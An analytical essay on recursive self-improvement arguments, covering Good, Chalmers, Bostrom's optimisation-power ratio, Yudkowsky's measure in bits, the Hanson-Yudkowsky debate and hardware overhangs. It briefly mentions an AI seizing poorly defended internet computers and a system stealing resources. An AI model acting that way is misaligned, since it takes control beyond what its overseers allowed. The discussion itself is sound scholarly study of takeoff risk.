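# Optimisation power and resistance to improvement in arguments about recursive self-improvement

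## The argument for an intelligence explosion and the ratio behind it

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, accelerating rise in the capability of artificial intelligence, driven by recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build better ones still. People have argued since the 1960s over whether this process would accelerate, continue slowly or stop. Much of the argument depends on how much effort goes into improving a system and how strongly the system resists improvement. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called these quantities optimisation power and recalcitrance, and divided the first by the second.

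Recursive self-improvement need not end in an explosion. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the term for any version of the loop, whether humans still do almost all the work or AI does all of it, and whether a system edits its own files or builds a new system from scratch. This includes cases where the loop only multiplies the speed of progress by some factor, or where the gains soon run out. In this wide sense, the loop already exists on a small scale. Researchers have used AI to find better algorithms for training neural networks, to speed up a basic matrix calculation and to write some of the code for new AI systems. The dispute is about what the loop does as AI takes over more of the work.

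### Good's argument and the step it leaves open

In 1951 Alan Turing suggested that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", as Luke Muehlhauser (2012) records in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas on the subject. The statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism for this in 1959 and named it an "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He thought the prospect was hopeful, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

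In this argument, an ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

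Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. His premises support only the first round, in which a machine that designs better than people do can build a better machine than people could have built. As Ord points out, Good only implies that the new machine and its successors will then do the same. Repetition alone is also not enough for an explosion, because the outcome depends on how large each gain is and how much harder the next one becomes.

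In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) reconstructs the argument step by step to find which assumptions it depends on. He imagines a chain of machines, each of which creates the next and is less intelligent than its creation by at least some fixed margin. If the chain continues and the margins add up, it ends in superintelligence, a system at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. The chain continues only if increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial one in the argument.

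Some arithmetic shows how much the argument depends on it. If the first machine scores 100 on some scale of intelligence and every machine builds a successor 10 per cent better than itself, the scores run 110, 121, 133, and after 25 generations the latest machine is more than ten times as capable as the first. Chalmers describes a way for the thesis to fail, in which a 10 per cent gain leads to a 5 per cent gain at the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The scores then run 110, 115.5, 118.4, 119.9, and they never pass 122. Every machine in this second chain still designs a better one, for ever, as Good said it could, but the total improvement is little more than a fifth.

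Chalmers sees two other ways for the thesis to fail. Intelligence may have an upper limit, or it may diverge from design ability, so that more intelligent systems are not better designers. He also notes that the argument needs only one type of system to sustain sufficient gains for, say, a hundred rounds. The thesis does not have to hold for every possible system or continue to infinity. Chalmers also offers a version that replaces "intelligence", which is hard to define, with programming ability. If better programmers can build still better programmers, each gain in programming ability will lead to further gains, and other abilities will increase to the extent that they correlate with it.

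Good's argument also implies no timescale. A chain of ever better machines might unfold over a weekend or a thousand years. Chalmers gets a timescale only by adding the premise that the machines will run on hardware much faster than the human brain.

### Bostrom's ratio

Chapter 4 of Bostrom's book is an attempt to supply the clock. He writes:

*rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance*

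Optimisation power is the effort put into making a system more intelligent, weighted by quality, so an hour of a first-rate engineer's time counts for more than an hour of a novice's. The effort may come from the project's own staff, from outside researchers whose results the project can use, or from the system itself. (Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who wrote about self-improving AI before Bostrom's book, uses the same phrase to mean roughly a mind's power to steer events towards the outcomes it prefers.) Recalcitrance is how much effort a given gain in intelligence requires, or the inverse of the system's responsiveness to that effort.

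Because progress depends on both quantities, more effort does not guarantee faster progress. Suppose a runner trains for 100 hours in her first year and cuts her ten-kilometre time by five minutes. In her second year she trains for 200 hours and cuts it by two minutes. Her effort has doubled, but each minute of improvement now takes 100 hours of training instead of 20. Resistance has therefore risen fivefold, and she is improving at two-fifths of her earlier rate.

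Resistance does not have to rise this way. Bostrom accepts that people often make the easiest improvements first, so later ones are harder, but he adds that some improvements make further ones easier. He compares the process to a jigsaw puzzle, where the corners and edges go in quickly, the middle is slow, and the last pieces are easy again because few places remain for them.

In the runner's case, the figure for recalcitrance came from dividing hours by minutes, not from measuring her resistance to improvement directly. Bostrom says that anyone who knew the effort going into an AI system and the rate of improvement it produced could likewise calculate the system's recalcitrance. This makes the ratio hard to dispute, and *Superintelligence 6*, a 2014 post for an online reading group on the book, calls it "true by definition". But the ratio alone predicts nothing. If progress in AI stalled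 while spending kept rising, the formula would still hold, with a higher value for recalcitrance. Any forecast needs separate claims about how optimisation power and recalcitrance will change.

Bostrom himself calls the expression "merely qualitative" until someone specifies how to quantify intelligence, effort and resistance. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, replied to a critical review of his book in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. It says Bostrom offered his equations as illustrations and treated intelligence as a single number only to simplify.

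### Takeoff and its three speeds

Bostrom applies the ratio to the takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. He defines the takeoff as starting when a machine matches a representative human adult who has the information sources and technological aids of a developed country in 2014, and ending when a machine vastly exceeds the combined intellect of humanity. When a takeoff will start is a separate question from how long it will last, so someone could think human-level machines are very far off and still expect the takeoff to last a few days.

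Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long they last and considers what people could do during each. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, long enough to train experts, negotiate treaties and replace policies that fail. A moderate takeoff lasts months or years, so governments could respond through existing institutions but would have little time to build new ones. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days (his next chapter extends this to weeks), so the outcome would depend almost entirely on preparations made beforehand.

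Bostrom concedes that historical precedent seems to support a slow takeoff. The Agricultural Revolution took centuries to millennia and the Industrial Revolution took decades to centuries, and no change of comparable size has happened faster. He still considers a slow takeoff improbable because of how he expects optimisation power and resistance to improvement to change.

He expects effort to rise in two phases. When a system reaches human level, most of the work of improving it still comes from outside, and its promise attracts more researchers, money and computing power. Later the system may become capable enough to do most of the work itself, a point he calls the crossover. From then on, each gain in capability also increases the effort available for the next improvement. In his view, resistance may stay level or fall around the human level, partly because a new system might have large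 stocks of computing power and written knowledge still to exploit. If effort grows fast enough, he argues, a fast or moderate takeoff could follow even if resistance stays constant or rises slightly.

Bostrom's conclusion is more guarded than its reputation. He writes that a fast or moderate takeoff "looks more likely" but that a slow one "cannot be excluded", and he admits that nobody yet knows the shape of the recalcitrance curve in the relevant region. *Superintelligence 6* sets out the case in ten numbered steps, which makes it easier to see how the parts connect. One step, for which the post cites no page of the chapter, is that resistance will not grow much between the crossover and superintelligence. Bostrom's reasons for expecting low resistance mostly apply near human level, but much of the progress towards superintelligence happens above it.

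### Linear, exponential and super-exponential growth

Writers on both sides use "explosive" to describe several different kinds of growth. The table below shows each kind over four years, starting from a value of 2.

| Kind of growth | Rule | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | add 2 every year | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Exponential | double every year | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
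| Super-exponential, without a singularity | square the number every year | 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 | 65,536 |
| Super-exponential, with a singularity | the first doubling takes two years, and each later one half as long as the one before | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 8 | infinite |

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, as Bostrom's ratio implies when effort and resistance are both constant. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period, like money at compound interest. Super-exponential growth eventually overtakes every exponential curve because its growth rate keeps rising.

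Ord divides this last kind in two. In the squaring example, the number after ten years has 309 digits, but it is finite, as it is at every later date. In the bottom row, the doublings take two years, one year, six months, three months and so on. These intervals add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings happen before year 4. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, and growth towards it singular growth. The schedule comes from a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky, quoted by Chalmers, about AI systems that design faster computer chips and then run on those chips to do the next round of design. Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete.

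Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Those who use singular models mean that the curve may fit well over a large range of capability before growth reaches some limit, much as an exponential can describe the early spread of an epidemic before it runs out of people to infect.

The names describe the shape of a curve but indicate little about its speed. For the first three years the singular row is the slowest in the table or tied for slowest, and an observer in year 3 would have no reason, from its height alone, to expect the growth that follows. Exponential growth can be slow or fast depending on the doubling time. Bostrom's scenarios include exponential growth that doubles a system's capability in seconds, which would be a very fast takeoff without a singularity.

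### What remains in dispute

Since the ratio holds by definition, the disagreement is about its two terms, effort and resistance. A project that depends on human engineers and purchased computers can increase its effort only as fast as it can hire and buy, whereas a system that does most of its own improving adds to the effort with every gain. It is unclear how close AI would have to come to doing all the work before this made a difference. Resistance may rise as the easy discoveries run out, stay constant, or fall when some obstacle is overcome.

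A takeoff depends on whether optimisation power or resistance to improvement grows faster, so agreeing on the direction in which each changes would not settle whether one occurs. Sebastian Benthall's *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2015) describes a case in which both rise in step with the system's intelligence. Growth then becomes linear, even though the system keeps improving itself.

It is unclear whether anyone can measure intelligence, effort or resistance, and Benthall observes that Bostrom provides no units for them. MIRI's reply raises a related worry, that the skill which improves itself might grow quickly while the abilities people care about lag far behind, in which case no single number would describe the system. Chalmers warns that an argument for an explosion which succeeds on one measure of intelligence will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one, such as a logarithmic measure. For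 example, the exponential row of the table runs 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, but counting doublings would give 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for the same history, which shows no acceleration.

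## What optimisation power means and who supplies it

Bostrom uses "optimisation power" to mean a kind of effort, while Yudkowsky uses it to mean how good a result is compared with what chance would have produced. If one person opens a combination lock by trying codes all afternoon and another opens it in a second because she remembers the code, the first has made much more effort, but both get the same score on Yudkowsky's measure because they reached the same result.

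### Yudkowsky's measure in bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky proposes to measure how small a target a process hits. The calculation needs a set of possible outcomes and a ranking of them from worst to best:

*Yudkowsky's optimisation power, in bits = −log₂ (number of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved / number of possible outcomes)*

Suppose someone has 1,024 designs for a paper aeroplane and wants the one that flies furthest. If she picks the best, only 1 design in 1,024 does as well, and her score is 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10. The second-best design scores 9 bits, the 512th scores 1 bit, and the worst scores 0. Each extra bit halves the share of designs that do at least as well, so a 20-bit result is about one in a million, as Yudkowsky notes in *Optimization* (2008). Manufactured objects would score far higher. For example, almost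 every way of arranging the atoms in a car produces something that is not a vehicle.

Some outcomes are more likely than others even when nobody is trying to bring them about. To account for this, the formula uses probabilities instead of counts, and the fraction becomes the chance of getting an outcome at least this good without anyone trying.

### Why Yudkowsky divides by resources

The score doesn't account for the resources used to reach the result. One reader of *Optimization* pointed out that by this measure, trying every option in turn is usually the best method. To correct for this, Yudkowsky divides the score by the resources used, and he defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", or hitting small targets with few resources in many kinds of task. He calls evolution stupid by human standards because, although it produced butterflies, which no engineer can yet build,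 it used a global ecosystem and billions of years to do so.

The economist Robin Hanson objected that simply dividing by resources made little sense. He suggested a production function, a formula relating output on a task to each input. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky conceded that his method was "very naive" and gave an example in which it fails. One mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion arithmetic operations, and another 80 bits with two trillion. Both score 40 bits per trillion operations, but he thinks the second is probably much better designed.

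Because the measure is logarithmic, a searcher who tries options at random and keeps the best gains only about one bit each time the number of tries doubles. Doubling the resources of a blind search would raise its score from 40 bits to about 41, so a mind that reaches 80 must be searching much more cleverly. Yudkowsky accepted that he might have to settle for a partial ranking, in which one mind counts as more intelligent than another if it does better with the same resources. Many pairs of minds would then be unranked.

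### How the score depends on the outcomes and the ranking

Changing the set of possible outcomes can change the score without changing the task. Suppose a program's goal is to print the smallest whole number it can, and it prints 0. The program scores about 33 bits if the printer can handle ten digits, and about 66 bits if the printer can handle twenty.

A rare result may also be easy to produce. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* compared two tasks that each call for a string of ten million ones and zeros. In the first, no two neighbouring digits may be the same. Only two strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the string must be a pleasant song when played as a music file. Far more strings qualify, so success scores less, but most people would find this task much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the alternating string would be harder for someone who could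 only submit random guesses and learn whether each was right. It seems easy because people see the pattern at once. This is a fair defence of the formula, but it also confirms that the score measures rarity and is a poor guide to how much work a given searcher has to do.

The ranking is also a problem because an observer can choose it after seeing the outcome. Any sequence of 30 coin flips scores 30 bits if someone claims afterwards that a hidden mind wanted exactly that sequence. *Introduction to Optimization*, a later attempt to define the concept, acknowledges that an observer can declare whatever a system did to be its goal and conclude that the system is a strong optimiser. Yudkowsky guards against this by requiring that a supposed goal improve predictions enough to justify the added complexity. The hidden mind fails this test because supposing that it exists does not help anyone predict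 the next flip.

Even a genuine ranking of outcomes leaves out how much better one is than another. The second-best of three outcomes gets the same score whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) reviews several attempts to account for such differences but finds none satisfactory. One attempt measures each outcome's value relative to the worst outcome. Adding a catastrophe to the list can then push the score as close to zero as one likes, even if the catastrophe has no chance of happening.

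A comment on the same review describes two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but pressing the first counts as vastly more bits of optimisation. The commenter adds that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so a sensible score needs a baseline for what would have happened anyway. In the commenter's view, choosing that baseline is most of the difficulty.

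Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to calculate exact scores for most real problems. He offered the formula as an ideal that practical methods could approximate. It may work well enough for that purpose, but it cannot be the numerator of Bostrom's ratio. Two equally skilled teams might each spend a year trying to improve an AI system, with one making its system much better and the other making no progress. In Bostrom's terms, both applied the same optimisation power, and the second team's system had higher recalcitrance. By Yudkowsky's measure, the first team applied more power, so the measure counts as effort a difference that recalcitrance is supposed to explain. One reader who returned to *Measuring Optimization Power* admitted to "thinking sloppily about power vs effort for years".

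### The three sources of effort

Optimisation effort usually comes from more than one source. A reader of *Optimization* said he might be able to build a motor vehicle with a workshop, a junkyard and the internet, but on a desert island he would manage a litter at best. Yudkowsky agreed that building a nuclear power plant takes a whole economy and a history of science, even though much of the extra effort comes at the end.

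Bostrom handles this by adding up the three sources of effort:

*optimisation power = effort from the system itself + effort from its project + usable effort from the rest of the world*

The rest of the world supplies published research, better chips and software that anyone can use. Only work the project can obtain counts, so a discovery a rival keeps secret adds nothing. The system contributes whatever work it does on improving itself or designing a successor. A highly capable system that spends all its time answering customers' questions adds no optimisation power itself, although the money it earns may pay for more engineers.

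Bostrom expects total optimisation power to rise both before crossover, as success attracts support, and after it, as the system's own contribution grows. The early rise could be especially steep if a small project's success surprises the world and suddenly attracts intense interest. The project's existing researchers may also work harder. Bostrom grants that some of the new effort would go to competing projects.

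A rise in optimisation power before crossover is plausible, but the argument for it is not very informative. Promising projects in many fields attract money and staff without growing explosively, and Bostrom does not estimate how large the increase would be. The rise after crossover does not depend on investors' enthusiasm, but it requires a system that can do most of the work of improving itself and whose contribution keeps pace with its capability.

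### A worked example of crossover

In the table below, human effort stays at 90 units a year, of which the project supplies 60 and the rest of the world 30. The system starts by contributing 10 units. Resistance is constant, so every five units of effort in one year raise the system's contribution by one unit in the next.

| Year | Project | Rest of the world | System | Total | System's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
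| 0 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| 1 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 120 | 25% |
| 2 | 60 | 30 | 54 | 144 | 38% |
| 3 | 60 | 30 | 83 | 173 | 48% |
| 4 | 60 | 30 | 117 | 207 | 57% |
| 5 | 60 | 30 | 159 | 249 | 64% |

Crossover comes between years 3 and 4, when the system's contribution passes 90. The total grows by 20 per cent a year both before and after crossover. In this example the loop is already at work in year 0 and becomes a larger part of the total over time, whereas Bostrom treats crossover as the start of a new phase.

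At crossover, the system supplies as much effort as all the humans together, so the total is twice what the humans supply alone. If resistance is the same, progress is twice as fast as it would be without the system's help. That is a large change for a research field, but far smaller than the speedup needed for a takeoff that lasts days.

A rise in human effort can also postpone crossover while making progress faster. If human effort in the example grew by 50 per cent a year, the system would contribute 200 units in year 4 instead of 117, but humans would contribute 456, so the system's share would be only 31 per cent. That share would level off at 40 per cent, so crossover would never come, even though the system would be improving faster than in the table. Judging how fast AI is improving therefore requires looking at the total as well as the system's share.

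### One project against the rest of the world

The table describes a single system and takes the outside world's contribution as given. Hanson thinks this contribution is the main reason to doubt that one project could pull far ahead of everyone else. He and Yudkowsky argued about it on a shared blog in 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts.

Hanson starts with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. He asks what would persuade an investor that the plan could work. The closest real case he knows is Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team built the first computer mouse and a working hypertext system, and demonstrated them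 to a thousand computer professionals in 1968. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubts that a few more insights would have saved it. He argues that most tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them.

Hanson sees the same difficulty in Bostrom's scenario. He regards intelligence as a name for being good at many mental tasks, each of which draws on many separate skills. A project trying to surpass the world at innovation would have to improve thousands of components while everyone else was also trying to improve them. Selling its improvements would help its rivals, but keeping them secret would deprive it of the revenue it needed to grow. Hanson accepts that smarter machines could greatly speed up the growth of the whole economy, but he objects to the idea that the gains would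 stay in one place.

Suppose a project does 1 per cent of the world's AI research, supplying 1 unit of effort to everyone else's 99. If it invents a tool that doubles productivity and sells it to everyone, the figures become 2 and 198, and its share stays the same. If it keeps this tool and all later ones secret, it needs seven doublings to overtake the others, even if they make no progress in the meantime.

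Yudkowsky replied that Hanson's comparison left out the most important feature, which he called recursivity. This is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He also pointed to cumulative advantage, in which earlier gains help to produce later ones. In his view, these factors explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. He titled a later chapter "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive". The mouse made computers easier to use, but it did not make the people who had to invent the next tool any cleverer. An AI system that redesigned itself well would improve the designer along with the tools. Yudkowsky added that an AI that took over poorly defended computers on the internet might then defend them against other AIs, whereas many competitors can use a good design at once.

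Hanson said he was not sure he understood recursivity, and he saw no reason why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

Neither historical case is decisive. Engelbart's failure is good evidence that an early lead in useful tools does not grow by itself, but his team remained human, so the case is weak evidence about a system that can replace the toolmakers. Human brains did outgrow every rival, but chimpanzees could not copy them, whereas AI companies can read one another's papers and hire one another's staff. Hanson attributes the more even spread of gains from farming and industry mainly to information leaking more easily than in earlier transitions.

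Much therefore depends on how fast improvements spread compared with how fast they build on one another. If a project doubles its productivity every year and its rivals match each advance six months later, it will stay about 40 per cent ahead of them. If it doubles its productivity every month, with the same delay, it will be 64 times as productive as they are. The project with 1 per cent of the world's research would then supply 64 units of effort for every 99 from the others, and a delay of seven months would let it out-produce them combined. Hanson's argument is strong if improvement takes years but much weaker if it takes weeks, so it cannot rule out a concentrated explosion without an independent reason to think that improvement will be slow.

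Hanson later gave a reason of this kind. According to a forum post on his essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he considers three kinds of technology rare: those that advance in very large jumps, those that improve abilities broadly, and powerful ones that a single project keeps secret for long. To pull far ahead, a project would seem to need a technology with all three features. A reader replied that the first two probably occur together in this case, since the ability to self-improve would lead to fast progress. If so, the combination is more likely than the product of the three separate probabilities, although the project would still have to keep its technology secret for a long time.

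In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) later tried to make the disagreement more precise by asking what returns a mind gets from reinvesting its abilities in improving those abilities. He proposed that each side draw the curve it expects these returns to follow and state which alternatives it thinks history has ruled out.

### Whether more AI workers means proportionally more effort

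Once a company has trained an AI system, it can run as many copies of it as its computing power allows. Twice as many copies may supply less than twice as much optimisation power, because some of them may do the same work.

If each worker in a field with 100 promising experiments picks one at random without consulting the others, ten workers will try between nine and ten different experiments on average, so very little of their work overlaps. With 100 workers the average is only 63, and with 200 it is 87, so the second hundred workers add only about 23 new experiments.

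A manager who assigned the experiments could avoid this waste up to the hundredth worker. Workers beyond that would help only if they could think of new experiments or do the existing ones better. Copies of an AI system may be easier to manage than people, because they can share a full record of what each has tried. But copies with the same training may tend to think of the same experiment first, so without coordination they could overlap even more than workers who choose at random.

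Economists often represent duplicated work by raising the number of workers to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.7, ten times as many workers supply about five times as much effort, and a hundred times as many supply about 25 times as much. The worked example of crossover assumed 90 units of human effort. If a single copy of the system supplied one unit, matching the humans would take 90 copies with no duplicated work, and about 620 with a power of 0.7. Duplication on this scale would delay crossover but would not prevent it if the company could keep adding copies.

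The penalty applies to the number of workers, not their speed. One worker who thinks ten times as fast can see the result of the first experiment before choosing the second, while ten workers who start together must choose without it. So unless the experiments are slow enough to delay the work, making a system ten times faster should add more effort than running ten copies of it. The penalty also does not apply to better judgement about which experiments to try, which Bostrom's definition already counts because it weights effort by quality.

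## What makes a system hard or easy to improve

Bostrom suggests that resistance to improvement may stay level or fall around the human level. He thinks it is unsafe to assume that improving a very capable machine is harder than building it, because the two tasks may involve different kinds of work. He compares several routes to greater intelligence and finds resistance fairly high on those that rely on human brains.

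### Improving human brains

People could become more intelligent through better food, schooling, drugs or genes. Food is the simplest example of rising resistance. Curing severe malnutrition brings large gains, but all except the poorest countries have already dealt with most of it, and extra food doesn't make a well-fed child more intelligent. Bostrom suspects that the easiest gains from education have also already been made.

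Resistance to improving human intelligence through drugs or genetics may fall before it rises. Medicine has neglected drugs that help healthy people think better, so a serious effort might find some easy gains. Selective breeding would take many generations, but cheap genetic testing would let parents choose embryos with useful gene variants that already exist in the population. Once the best variants were common, further progress would need new methods. The children would also have to grow up before they could contribute. More effort would not shorten this delay, so Bostrom thinks it counts strongly against a fast or moderate takeoff by this route.

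Organisations also improve slowly, despite enormous effort to improve them. Bostrom estimates that humanity's total capacity grows by perhaps a couple of per cent a year. Some of that effort only prevents decline, because an organisation that works well may stop doing so when its circumstances change.

### Emulated brains

Whole brain emulation would mean scanning a brain in fine detail and running a model of it on a computer. The first emulation might require hundreds of scanning machines and new methods of interpreting the images. Improving it afterwards would mostly be a software problem. Programmers could try adding neurons to one area of the cortex, or find a simpler model of each neuron that worked just as well. If scanning was the last obstacle and computing power was plentiful, programmers might have neglected efficiency until then, so easy savings would remain. People with other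 talents could also be scanned. Managers would have to learn how best to use workers whom they could copy, reset and run at different speeds.

Resistance would probably rise again once programmers had removed the worst inefficiencies and tried the most promising changes. Scanning more brains would add less and less, because copies of one brain could each train in a different field. Politics could also make progress harder or easier, so recalcitrance in Bostrom's sense depends on law as well as engineering. Emulations and their supporters might win limits on copying or a minimum wage, or competition might weaken such protections.

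Bostrom expects that once researchers have emulated an insect brain, they will have a fair idea of how much work remains before they can emulate a human one. AI may have no such milestone, so researchers might seem far from finished until a breakthrough shows that they are close.

### Algorithms and the missing insight

An AI system's algorithms are the procedures it uses to learn and solve problems. Better algorithms get more out of the same data and hardware. Bostrom thinks resistance to improvement could be extremely low if a single missing insight had delayed human-level AI while everything else was ready. Improving other parts of the system might do little until someone found that insight, and the system might then go from well below human level to well above it.

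A participant in the online reading group behind *Superintelligence 6* objected that this rarely happens on a large scale, and that Bostrom could say the same of any unfinished project. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (2018) calls it grossly implausible that one insight would be enough, citing the complexity of human intelligence and 60 years of slow but steady progress in AI. One reader, however, remembered that progress as rather jumpy.

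In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano writes that he knows of no really good example of a missing insight that suddenly made something important work. He says people have almost always found the insight long before they needed it, or found a weak version and improved it over a long period. Important technologies, he adds, usually follow inferior versions. He thinks the best exception is nuclear weapons, where physics explains the jump because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones and a chain reaction needs a large minimum scale. Anyone who expects a similar jump in AI needs a comparable reason, and Bostrom does not give one.

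Low resistance can also look like high resistance. Bostrom imagines an AI system that has a specialised part and a general-purpose part, and always uses the better of their two solutions. In the table below, engineers put the same effort into improving the general-purpose part each year and don't work on the specialised part.

| Performance | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
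| Specialised part | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| General part | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
| Whole system | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 160 | 320 |

For three years the engineers' work makes no visible difference, so anyone calculating resistance from effort and results would conclude that the system can't be improved. In year 4 resistance seems to suddenly drop, although the general part has doubled every year.

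*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls this argument circular because it assumes that the general part improves quickly, which is what Bostrom needs to prove. The objection is right about speed, because if the general part took ten years to double, the whole system would improve just as slowly after the threshold. But the example still shows that a period without visible progress is poor evidence of high resistance.

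Bostrom takes another argument of this kind from Yudkowsky. On a scale of intelligence that runs from a rock through bacteria, spiders, lizards, mice and chimpanzees to humans, a dull person and Einstein are almost at the same point, though people tend to see them as opposite ends of the scale. AI could therefore improve steadily for decades while still seeming stupid, and then pass through the whole human range in what looked like a sudden jump.

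The *Critique* replies that a short distance on such a scale implies nothing about how long AI will take to cross it. One reader answered that any sensible measure of distance should have some relation to time. Suppose AI takes 50 years to reach the level of a dull person, and the gap from there to Einstein is a hundredth of the distance already covered. AI would cross that gap in six months at the same pace, or in five years at a tenth of the pace. The argument therefore needs a claim about speed as well as distance. It also covers only the human range, and the scale that makes Einstein seem close to everyone else may put superintelligence far above him.

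### Content and hardware overhangs

Bostrom's other two ways to improve an AI system are to give it more content, meaning data and knowledge, and more hardware. Either could be very easy at first if there is an overhang, a stock of unused data or hardware that a new method could exploit at once. People have already done the hard work of discovering things and writing them down, so a machine that could understand text might learn a great deal quickly by reading the internet. If a successful system ran on modest hardware, its owners could buy hundreds or thousands of times as much. Gains would become harder once the system had read everything useful and its owners had bought the available chips, because further improvement would require new discoveries and more chip production.

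One participant in the reading group tried to estimate a hardware overhang. He imagined an AI system in 2030 that ran on $100 million of hardware. A large government with $100 billion to spend could provide 1,000 times as much. He thought engineers could also make the software 1,000 times more efficient, for a millionfold gain within about two years, before the system did anything to improve itself.

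Another participant asked why engineers would not have made the software efficient earlier. The reply was that programmers first get something working and worry about speed afterwards. This is often true of prototypes, but the full millionfold gain would require the developers to have reached human level on a thousandth of the available hardware, with software that wasted almost all of that thousandth.

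The most direct objection in *Superintelligence 6* is that developers would probably have used up both overhangs before reaching human level. A machine that could read very fast would have read most of the internet while it was still learning to read well. If extra hardware was cheap and useful, the developers would already have bought it. The *Critique* agrees about hardware, arguing that researchers with a promising system would not "leave money on the table".

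One participant suggested in Bostrom's defence that less capable systems may be unable to read, so the internet would be useless to them until they crossed some threshold. The participant recognised that Bostrom would then have to explain the threshold instead. The participant also suggested that a human-level system might earn or steal resources that its makers lacked. That could make a large difference to a few people working in a basement, but not to a government project that already had all the hardware it could use.

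Later events have favoured the sceptics on content. Large language models learned from a large part of the internet's text while their abilities were still far below human level. A future system might learn more from the same text, but that would require better algorithms. The *Critique* adds that the time a system takes to absorb data matters less than the time between one version and a more capable one. If researchers need two years to design a system that learns everything in a week, faster reading will hardly affect the pace of improvement.

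Another objection in the reading group was that an overhang is a one-off event. A project that buys 1,000 times as much hardware cannot repeat the purchase the next month. Yudkowsky points out in a different context that all gains happen only once, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice. A sequence of separate gains can still continue for a long time, and an overhang might start such a sequence.

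He explains how with an analogy to the first nuclear pile. Each neutron in it led on average to slightly fewer than one new neutron until the builders had added enough uranium. Once the average passed one, the reaction sustained itself, although the last bricks were no different from the others. More hardware could have a similar effect on an AI system because it makes each software improvement more valuable. For a company with annual costs of $10 million, an innovation that costs $1 million and makes everything 1 per cent more efficient is a poor investment because it saves only $100,000 a year. For a company with annual costs of $1 billion, it saves $10 million a year. Yudkowsky sees little prospect of estimating how likely such a trigger is. The one-off objection therefore shows that an overhang cannot sustain an explosion by itself, but an overhang might still start one.

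Extra hardware may also help less than its quantity suggests. The *Critique* points out that many calculations run faster on more processors only if programmers can divide them into parts that run at the same time. Some problems also become exponentially harder as they grow. If each added task in a scheduling problem doubles the work, 1,000 times as much computing power allows for only about ten more tasks. The reading-group participant who raised this difficulty acknowledged that practical methods for such problems had improved greatly over the previous decade, so the worst case may not be typical.

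### The cost of intelligence in human evolution

Yudkowsky treats the history of evolution as evidence about resistance, because only evolution has produced human intelligence from much simpler minds. By his dates, our ancestors took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, a small-brained early relative of humans, to *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million more to reach modern humans. If each improvement had been ten times as hard as the last, the second step should have taken far longer than the first. He concedes that the choice of fossils is arbitrary, but says brain size also grew at a steady or slightly rising rate over the whole period.

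He also infers from the growth of human brains that extra thinking was still worth the energy it used. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation allowed it to do the same work with 19 per cent. If extra thinking were worth little, evolution should have kept the energy saving and brains should have shrunk. Instead they grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Economists call a similar effect the Jevons paradox. For example, more efficient lamps can make light so cheap that people spend more on lighting in total.

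This is good evidence against the claim that any gain in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware. The mathematician John von Neumann was far more productive than the average person without having a brain even twice as large. But the evidence shows only that the returns on larger brains were substantial, and Yudkowsky admits that we can infer very little from it about exactly how large those returns were. The returns may also have levelled off recently, since Neanderthals possibly had larger brains than modern humans.

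A more serious problem is that resistance depends on how much effort each gain took, while the fossil record shows only how much time it took. In evolution, natural selection takes the place of effort. If selection for intelligence became three times as strong while intelligence kept improving at the same rate, each gain would have required three times as much selection. Yudkowsky accepts that selection on brains almost certainly did grow stronger, because humans increasingly competed by thinking.

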